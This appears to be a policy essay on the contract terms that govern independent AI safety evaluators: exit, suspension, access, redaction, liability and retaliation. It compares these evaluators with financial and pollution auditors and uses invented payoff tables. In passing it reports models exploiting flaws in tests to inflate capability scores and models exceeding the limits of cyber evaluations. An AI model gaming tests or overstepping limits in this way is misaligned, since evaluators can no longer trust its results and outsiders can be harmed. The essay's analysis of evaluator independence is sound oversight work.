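An experiment in India tested what happens when companies no longer choose or pay their outside checkers. The state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and plants normally hired and paid these auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator for two years to stop 233 of 473 plants, chosen at random, from choosing and paying their own auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

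In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random. The auditors received a fixed fee, paid from a central pool and high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Soon after the audits, other technicians visited some of the plants and repeated a sample of the measurements, which is called a back-check. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

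Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but back-checks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the usual variation in readings. The plants that had polluted most made the largest reductions. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that their honesty depended more on the system than on their character.

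The experiment changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, and later added a reward for accuracy, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Back-checks might have helped a good deal even if plants had kept paying their auditors, or auditors might have ignored the back-checks if they had still needed the plants' business.

The experiment tested the effect of making auditors less dependent on the plants they audited, but it did not compare auditors who could resign with auditors who could not. An auditor in the new system had little reason to threaten to resign, because the plant no longer controlled its income. The results support having someone other than the developer choose and pay evaluators, but they do not show that a stronger right to leave would make evaluators more honest. The plants also faced a regulator that could punish them for high readings, and without that regulator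 they might not have cut their pollution at all.

### Where the comparisons fail for AI

No law requires a frontier developer to get a clean safety report before it releases a model. Even Illinois's annual audits will leave the release decision with the developer. When an auditor leaves a listed company, the company has to find another and explain the change to investors, but an AI developer can often carry on without replacing an evaluator that leaves or explaining the departure. If the developer's shares do not trade publicly, the departure also cannot lower its share price.

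Financial auditing and AI evaluation both have few qualified checkers, but the shortage affects them differently. Four accounting firms audit most of the largest listed companies. Each firm is harder to replace because those companies must have an auditor and have few alternatives. An AI developer that does not need an evaluator can respond to a shortage by using none. The evaluator also has few other frontier developers to work with, while a large accounting firm has thousands of clients.

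Standards for how AI developers should work with outside assessors are also nascent, according to Brundage and colleagues, who note that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use private information. An AI evaluator that withdraws over missing records can't point to a rule that required it to, as an accountant can. It has to defend its own judgement that the records were important, and the developer can publicly call it unreasonable.

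Delays also matter more in AI evaluation. Companies publish accounts every year, so when an auditor leaves in June, its successor usually has some months to work. Brundage and colleagues warn that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks as the system changes. The delay at Social Science One frustrated the academics, but they were studying links that people had already shared, so the full dataset was still useful when it arrived. An evaluator that wins a dispute three and a half months after a model's release may get access to a model that the developer has already replaced.

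## How contract clauses shift the balance

An AI evaluator that cannot get records usually has only its contract to rely on, because it lacks the rules that support an accountant. Developers have published some of their contract wording, and researchers have proposed alternatives.

Anthropic's *Inbound Services Agreement* (2024) sets out standard terms for the company's contractors. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has used them with evaluators, and METR's October agreement gives METR much more freedom to publish. The terms are still a useful example of a supplier contract not adapted for independent evaluation. The statement of work for each job can override them, but only if it expressly refers to the terms it replaces. An evaluator that received such a contract would therefore have to negotiate every exception.

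OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's contracts with outside assessors. The excerpts cover confidentiality and publication but not suspension or early exit, though the full contracts may. Reuters has also seen a contract between an AI developer and an evaluator, but does not name either party.

### Ending the contract and paying for the work

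Under its supplier terms, Anthropic can end the agreement for convenience by written notice, with immediate effect, but the contractor cannot. The contractor can leave immediately only if Anthropic breaches its confidentiality duties or a few other sections. For any other serious breach, it must give written notice and allow Anthropic 30 days to fix the problem. If an evaluator complained about missing records two weeks before a release, the model would be out before the evaluator could leave. The evaluator would also have to show that the contract had promised it those records.

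A more balanced clause would let either side leave for convenience on the same notice, perhaps 30 days, and allow immediate termination only for listed causes. These could include a leak, which would let the developer end the agreement, and should include a refusal to hand over promised records, which would let the evaluator do so. Without the second cause, the evaluator would still have to wait until after the release to leave. The drawback for the developer is that it might have to host an evaluator it no longer wanted for another month.

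A developer without a termination right could also wait for the contract to expire. Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed-length assessment ends on the planned date even if questions remain open. They also describe a flexible assessment, which continues until the evaluator has finished specified tests or reached an agreed level of confidence. Under such a contract, a developer would gain less by responding slowly but could not plan its costs as precisely.

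The supplier terms also make leaving more expensive than being dismissed. Suppose a contractor has done 60 percent of a $100,000 job but has not yet sent an invoice. If Anthropic ends the contract for convenience, the contractor can bill it for $60,000. If the contractor leaves because Anthropic has breached the contract, it gets nothing under the payment clause, although it might be able to claim damages. A fairer clause would require the developer to pay for completed work whichever side left, even if the report was unfinished. The exception would be a contractor that had seriously broken the rules.

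OpenAI says that it offers all its assessors compensation, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most obvious way to buy a favorable report. But an evaluator that needs the money may still hesitate to leave if it is paid only for finishing the work. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund like the one Kalkar and colleagues want, except that an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help set it up. The developers might still jointly control the money unless someone outside the industry ran the fund.

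### Suspending work and revoking access

Anthropic can immediately suspend a contractor's access to protected information if it reasonably determines that the contractor is not following its privacy and security terms. The word "reasonably" gives the contractor grounds to object, but only after it has lost access. The clause does not require Anthropic to explain the suspension or set an end date. Either side can suspend its performance if a law or government order prohibits the work. The contractor has no right to pause for other reasons, such as missing records.

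Charnock and colleagues include terms for revoking access among the security measures a contract could contain, along with activity logs, company-managed laptops and limits on session length. They warn that overly restrictive controls could stop evaluators from following up unexpected findings. But they do not propose a limit on the length of a suspension or a right for the evaluator to suspend work.

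A contract could let the developer cut off access at once but require a written reason within two days and a decision on restoring access within a week. It could also add the lost days to the end of the evaluation. Each suspension would then take up the developer's staff time and might delay the report. The extra days would help the evaluator much less if the model had already been released. A matching right for the evaluator to pause would barely change the developer's stall payoff if the developer could release the model without the report.

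### Requests for more access

OpenAI's November 2026 agreement with Apollo Research lets OpenAI withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or the protection of intellectual property, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The intellectual property ground is very broad, since almost any detail of how a frontier company trains its models could qualify.

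OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo can speak to. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluations. This favours OpenAI, because an employee worried about safety may not want the company to know about the conversation.

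As an alternative, Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators the same access as the developer's own staff doing similar work, and granting further requests unless the developer has a specific reason not to. They acknowledge that the developer would find it harder to predict how much security work an assessment needed. The two sides might also disagree about whether a request was necessary.

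Kalkar and colleagues would send such disagreements to an outside arbitrator. Before testing, the evaluator would record what it wanted to find out and what evidence it needed. A developer that objected to a request would have to suggest another way to answer the question. If they still disagreed, the arbitrator would make a final and legally binding decision. The developer would lose the final say over its own secrets, which is probably why it would resist the idea. The arbitrator would also have to decide quickly for the decision to be useful before a release.

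Kalkar and colleagues want the evaluator to disclose any gaps that remain in the evidence and explain what it could not assess. "Insufficient evidence" would count as a valid finding. An evaluator could then respond to a refusal to share records without leaving the evaluation, and a developer could not get a favourable result by withholding them.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (May 2026) gives evaluators some technical arguments for more access. It recommends that reports describe how the evaluators set up a test, how much time and computing it used, and what might have distorted the result. In one of its examples, METR's initial results suggested that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. After human reviewers found that some successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. An evaluator that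 saw only the final scores could not have made this correction.

OpenAI writes in the playbook that it provides records of a model's reasoning when evaluators need them to assess problems such as deception. An evaluator could cite this when asking for records, but the playbook is a set of recommendations and does not oblige OpenAI to provide anything. The playbook does not cover suspension, exit, approval rights or retaliation.

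### Approval and redaction

The contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information in its reports without the developer's consent. Technology companies typically impose similar rules on other firms they work with. The clause's effect depends on what counts as confidential. The evaluator can still publish most of its findings if the term covers only source code and a few similar secrets, but the developer can block almost the whole report if it covers everything the evaluator learns inside the company.

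OpenAI's contract excerpts define confidential information broadly. One covers any information about OpenAI's business or technology that the assessor obtains while doing the work, as well as the assessor's own work product. Another lets an assessor publish its research if the use is not commercial, the text reveals no confidential information without advance permission, and OpenAI approves it in writing. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpt does not limit OpenAI's approval right to those grounds.

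The second excerpt also treats a model's outputs as confidential if the model is not public on the proposed publication date. An assessor might therefore be able to publish more after a release than before it, when its findings could still affect the decision to release. The definition covers individual versions of a model, so results from testing an early version that OpenAI never released could stay confidential even after the finished model came out.

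OpenAI's newer terms with Apollo are better for the evaluator. They rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. As thezvi quotes them, the terms still let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo may explain how the removal affects its conclusions.

Charnock and colleagues would give the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and request redactions of sensitive information, but the evaluator would control the text. The evaluator could also publish any unresolved disagreement alongside the findings. The developer would have to spend time checking reports and accept that some would be embarrassing. It would still have a good deal of protection, because the redaction categories Anthropic's chief executive has proposed, which the paper cites, include anything commercially sensitive.

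Another approach is to show the full report to a few people outside the team under review. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted reports to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators, while the public reads a shorter version. Kalkar and colleagues would send the full record to the company and to the body that oversees evaluators. Redacting a serious finding would then no longer hide it from everyone. But more people would know the developer's secrets, and the developer might worry about what a regulator would do with them.

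### What the evaluator can say and keep afterwards

Confidentiality duties under Anthropic's supplier terms cover the contractor's own work for Anthropic and continue indefinitely after the agreement ends. Neither side may make a public statement about the agreement without the other's written approval. An evaluator bound by these terms probably could not announce that it had left, and certainly could not publish what it had found.

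OpenAI's contract excerpts differ in their confidentiality terms. One makes the contract's own terms confidential, so an assessor would need OpenAI's permission to tell readers that OpenAI had to approve its report. In another, most information stops being confidential two years after one side shares it, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain secret. The two-year limit is reasonable for old business information but does little for an evaluator with a warning about a model that the developer will release next week.

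A narrower clause would let either side disclose that the evaluation took place, its dates and purpose, who ended it and the general reason. American law requires similar disclosures when a listed company changes its auditor. The developer could publish a reply alongside the evaluator's statement, but it would still risk bad publicity and might struggle to defend itself without revealing the information it wanted to protect.

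An evaluator's account of what happened is more persuasive if the evaluator has kept some evidence. Under Anthropic's supplier terms, a contractor must immediately hand over unfinished work when the agreement ends. It must also return and destroy any of Anthropic's intellectual property it holds, and confirm this in writing if Anthropic asks. Anthropic owns any intellectual property that either side creates in connection with the agreement, which for an evaluator could include new tests and draft findings. The evaluator would keep the methods it brought, but might have nothing left to support its account.

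Charnock and colleagues mention the option of escrow, in which a third party holds the evaluator's notes and releases them only under agreed conditions. An arbitrator or a court could then check who was right about a disputed finding. The developer would have to trust one more organisation with its secrets and probably share the cost of secure storage. Escrow would still be much safer than letting evaluators take their notes home.

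### Liability and the safe harbour

Anthropic's supplier terms generally limit each side's liability to the amount Anthropic pays under the contract, except for breaches of confidentiality. On a $100,000 job, a contractor could recover at most $100,000 for most breaches by Anthropic, but might owe far more if it published confidential information. An evaluator working for free under the same terms could recover nothing on most claims.

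The contractor must also cover Anthropic's losses from certain claims by outsiders, including claims that result from the contractor's negligence. Anthropic makes no matching promise. The obligation could be very expensive for the contractor in cyber testing, where models have already broken into real organisations' systems.

A safe harbour would reduce some of these risks. In *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues ask AI companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts because of their research. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) later offered legal language that developers could adopt. These proposals would help independent researchers most, since they often have no contract to protect them.

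Charnock and colleagues would put a similar promise into evaluation contracts. It would protect tests within the agreed scope and findings reported through the agreed process. It would protect an evaluator that left only if that process included a public statement about its departure. The developer would give up the right to sue over honest mistakes but could still sue an evaluator that deliberately went beyond the scope.

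Legal protection for evaluators can also go too far. The draft federal Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would give licensed evaluators immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, according to Kalkar and colleagues. A company damaged by a careless test might then be unable to recover its losses from the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues want safe harbours that avoid this gap and cover only auditors who follow established best practices. A contract could similarly limit the evaluator's liability for accidental leaks, require it to carry insurance, and leave it fully liable for deliberate leaks.

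### Retaliation

In September 2026 evaluators published a letter setting out minimum conditions for their work. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Reuters reports that the letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to AI companies and protection from retaliation.

A promise not to retaliate gives an evaluator little protection if the developer can still end the contract for convenience, because the developer never has to give a reason. The same problem arises if the developer can simply decline to renew. A stronger clause could require a written reason, reviewable by an arbitrator, whenever a developer ended or declined to renew a contract within, say, six months of a critical report. Such a clause would also make it harder for the developer to replace an evaluator that was both critical and incompetent.

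Charnock and colleagues also want individuals who report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the authorities to be safe from retaliation by the developer and their own evaluation organisation. They would keep any existing whistleblowing rights and add exceptions to confidentiality rules. Developers may fear that an evaluator would use such an exception to get around a redaction, so the contract would have to define which concerns qualify.

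The developer's employees may have more to lose than the evaluators. In CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed, says his former colleagues are afraid to speak and worry that someone will search their personal phones for messages to outside organisations. OpenAI disputes his account. A contract could name the subjects that employees may discuss with evaluators and bar the developer from punishing them for it. The developer would lose some control over these conversations, but it could still discipline someone who shared a secret outside the listed subjects.

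### Where the proposals are silent

Most of the proposals focus on getting evaluators into companies and letting them publish, with much less on how an evaluator could pause or leave.

| Proposal | Suspension | Exit |
|---|---|---|
| Charnock and colleagues | The developer can revoke access; no right for the evaluator to pause | Discuss a right for the developer to block publication, but none for the evaluator to leave |
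| The evaluators' letter, as Reuters summarises it | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, though protection from retaliation could limit dismissals |
| Brundage and colleagues' main recommendations | None | None, though their standard terms of engagement could include it |
| Longpre and colleagues | Protection against account suspension | None |
| Kalkar and colleagues' proposals on access and reporting | Arbitration of access disputes, but no right to pause | None |
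| OpenAI's playbook | None | None |

This may be because getting access at all was the main difficulty until recently. An organisation still seeking access to a company has little reason to use its bargaining power to negotiate the terms for leaving. But several of the proposals would help in a dispute, especially arbitration and the right to report missing evidence.

### One dispute under two contracts

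Suppose an evaluator is checking whether a developer's monitoring would catch misbehaving AI agents. Two weeks before the developer plans to release a new model, the evaluator asks for a week of agent logs. The developer refuses because the logs contain research secrets. The table gives invented payoffs for this dispute.

| What happens | Developer gets | Evaluator gets |
|---|---|---|
| The developer shares the logs and the evaluator finishes its report | 6.5 | 3.5 |
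| The developer refuses and the evaluator finishes a weaker report | 7 | 2.5 |
| The developer refuses and the evaluator leaves in silence | 6 | 2 |
| The developer refuses and the evaluator leaves and explains why | 4 | 3 |

Under the first contract, the developer must approve anything the evaluator publishes, and the evaluator may leave only if it says nothing publicly. The evaluator's payoff would be 2 for leaving and 2.5 for finishing a weaker report, so it stays. The developer expects this and withholds the logs, since its payoff is 7 for refusing and 6.5 for sharing. The report comes out on time, and readers may never learn that the logs existed.

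An evaluator with strict standards might rather leave than sign a weak report. If the developer believed this, it would value sharing the logs at 6.5 and losing the evaluator at 6, so it would share them. But the difference is only half a unit, and a slightly greater worry about secrets would change the developer's decision.

Under the second contract, the evaluator may pause its work, take the dispute to the developer's board, and announce publicly that it has withdrawn and why. The contract also gives the developer two days to explain its refusal in writing or offer an alternative, after which the board has five days to decide. If the board orders the developer to share the logs, the evaluator has a week left, which is enough if it needs five days to analyse them. Without these deadlines, the developer could wait until the board's next regular meeting, which might come after the release.

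The evaluator pauses only its review of the monitoring, so that it does not finish a review it distrusts while the board considers the dispute. It continues its other tests because with a complete pause it would lose days it could not get back, and the developer could still release on schedule.

If the board supports the refusal, the evaluator gets 3 by leaving and explaining why, and 2.5 by finishing the weaker report, so its threat to leave is credible. The developer would get 4 if the evaluator left publicly and 6.5 if it shared the logs, so it shares them, probably before the board has to meet, and the evaluator gets its evidence without leaving. The developer might ask the evaluator to read the logs on a company laptop and take no copies.

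The second contract can also fail. If other developers stopped inviting evaluators that had left publicly, leaving might be worth only 2.3 to the evaluator, and it would then finish the weaker report, as under the first contract. Or the logs might show that the monitoring barely worked. Sharing them would then be worth only 3.5 to the developer, and it would prefer to let the evaluator leave and explain why. If the contract gave the developer two days to check the evaluator's statement for secrets, the public would learn of the dispute five days before the release. The public would not learn what was in the logs, but customers and officials could ask about them.

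The evaluator would have an even better option if the contract let it finish the report and state that the developer had refused to share the logs. Suppose this option were worth 3.2 to the evaluator and 5.5 to the developer. The evaluator would prefer it to leaving, and the developer would still do better by sharing the logs. Apollo's right to report that OpenAI has declined to attest to a finding works similarly.

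The developer also has to decide which contract to sign. In this dispute it would get 7 under the first contract and 6.5 under the second, so it has a reason to prefer the first. It might still choose the second if customers or governments trusted the resulting report more and that trust were worth more than half a unit. A developer that expected to have something to hide would be less likely to sign the second contract.

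### Why developers want broad powers, and what narrower ones could do

Developers have good reasons to want to revoke access quickly. Someone might steal an evaluator's password, or an evaluator might copy files without permission. Tests can also endanger outsiders, as Anthropic's did in July. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended limits of a cyber evaluation. Giving thirty days' notice or waiting for a board to meet would be far too slow in such cases.

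An emergency justifies an immediate suspension, but usually not the end of the whole evaluation. A narrow clause could list the emergencies that allow the developer to act without notice and limit the suspension to the affected systems. If a cyber test spread beyond its test environment, for example, the developer could shut it down while the evaluator continued to interview staff and read documents. The clause could also end the suspension after a week unless the developer explained in writing why the danger remained.

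Broad confidentiality is convenient for developers because they cannot predict everything an embedded evaluator will come across. The evaluator may also fail to recognise a secret, since competitors could learn a great deal from a detail that seems harmless. Once the evaluator has published that detail, a court cannot undo the disclosure, and a small nonprofit could not pay for the damage.

A developer could protect most of these secrets without a right to approve the whole report. The contract could list the kinds of information that need protection, let the evaluator read the most sensitive material only on site, and give the developer a few days to check each draft for leaks. If the two sides disagreed about a passage, the evaluator could publish the report without it while an arbitrator decided. A waiting period before evaluators could join a competitor would help protect some of what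 they remember, but it would also make evaluators harder to recruit.

The two sides could agree on the wording of a withdrawal statement before the evaluation starts. It might say only that the evaluator left on a certain date because it did not receive records it needed to assess the developer's monitoring. This would reveal almost nothing to a competitor. If the subject was secret, for example because the evaluation concerned an unannounced model, the statement could describe it more generally. The developer would still face awkward questions, but a confidentiality clause does not need to protect it from those.
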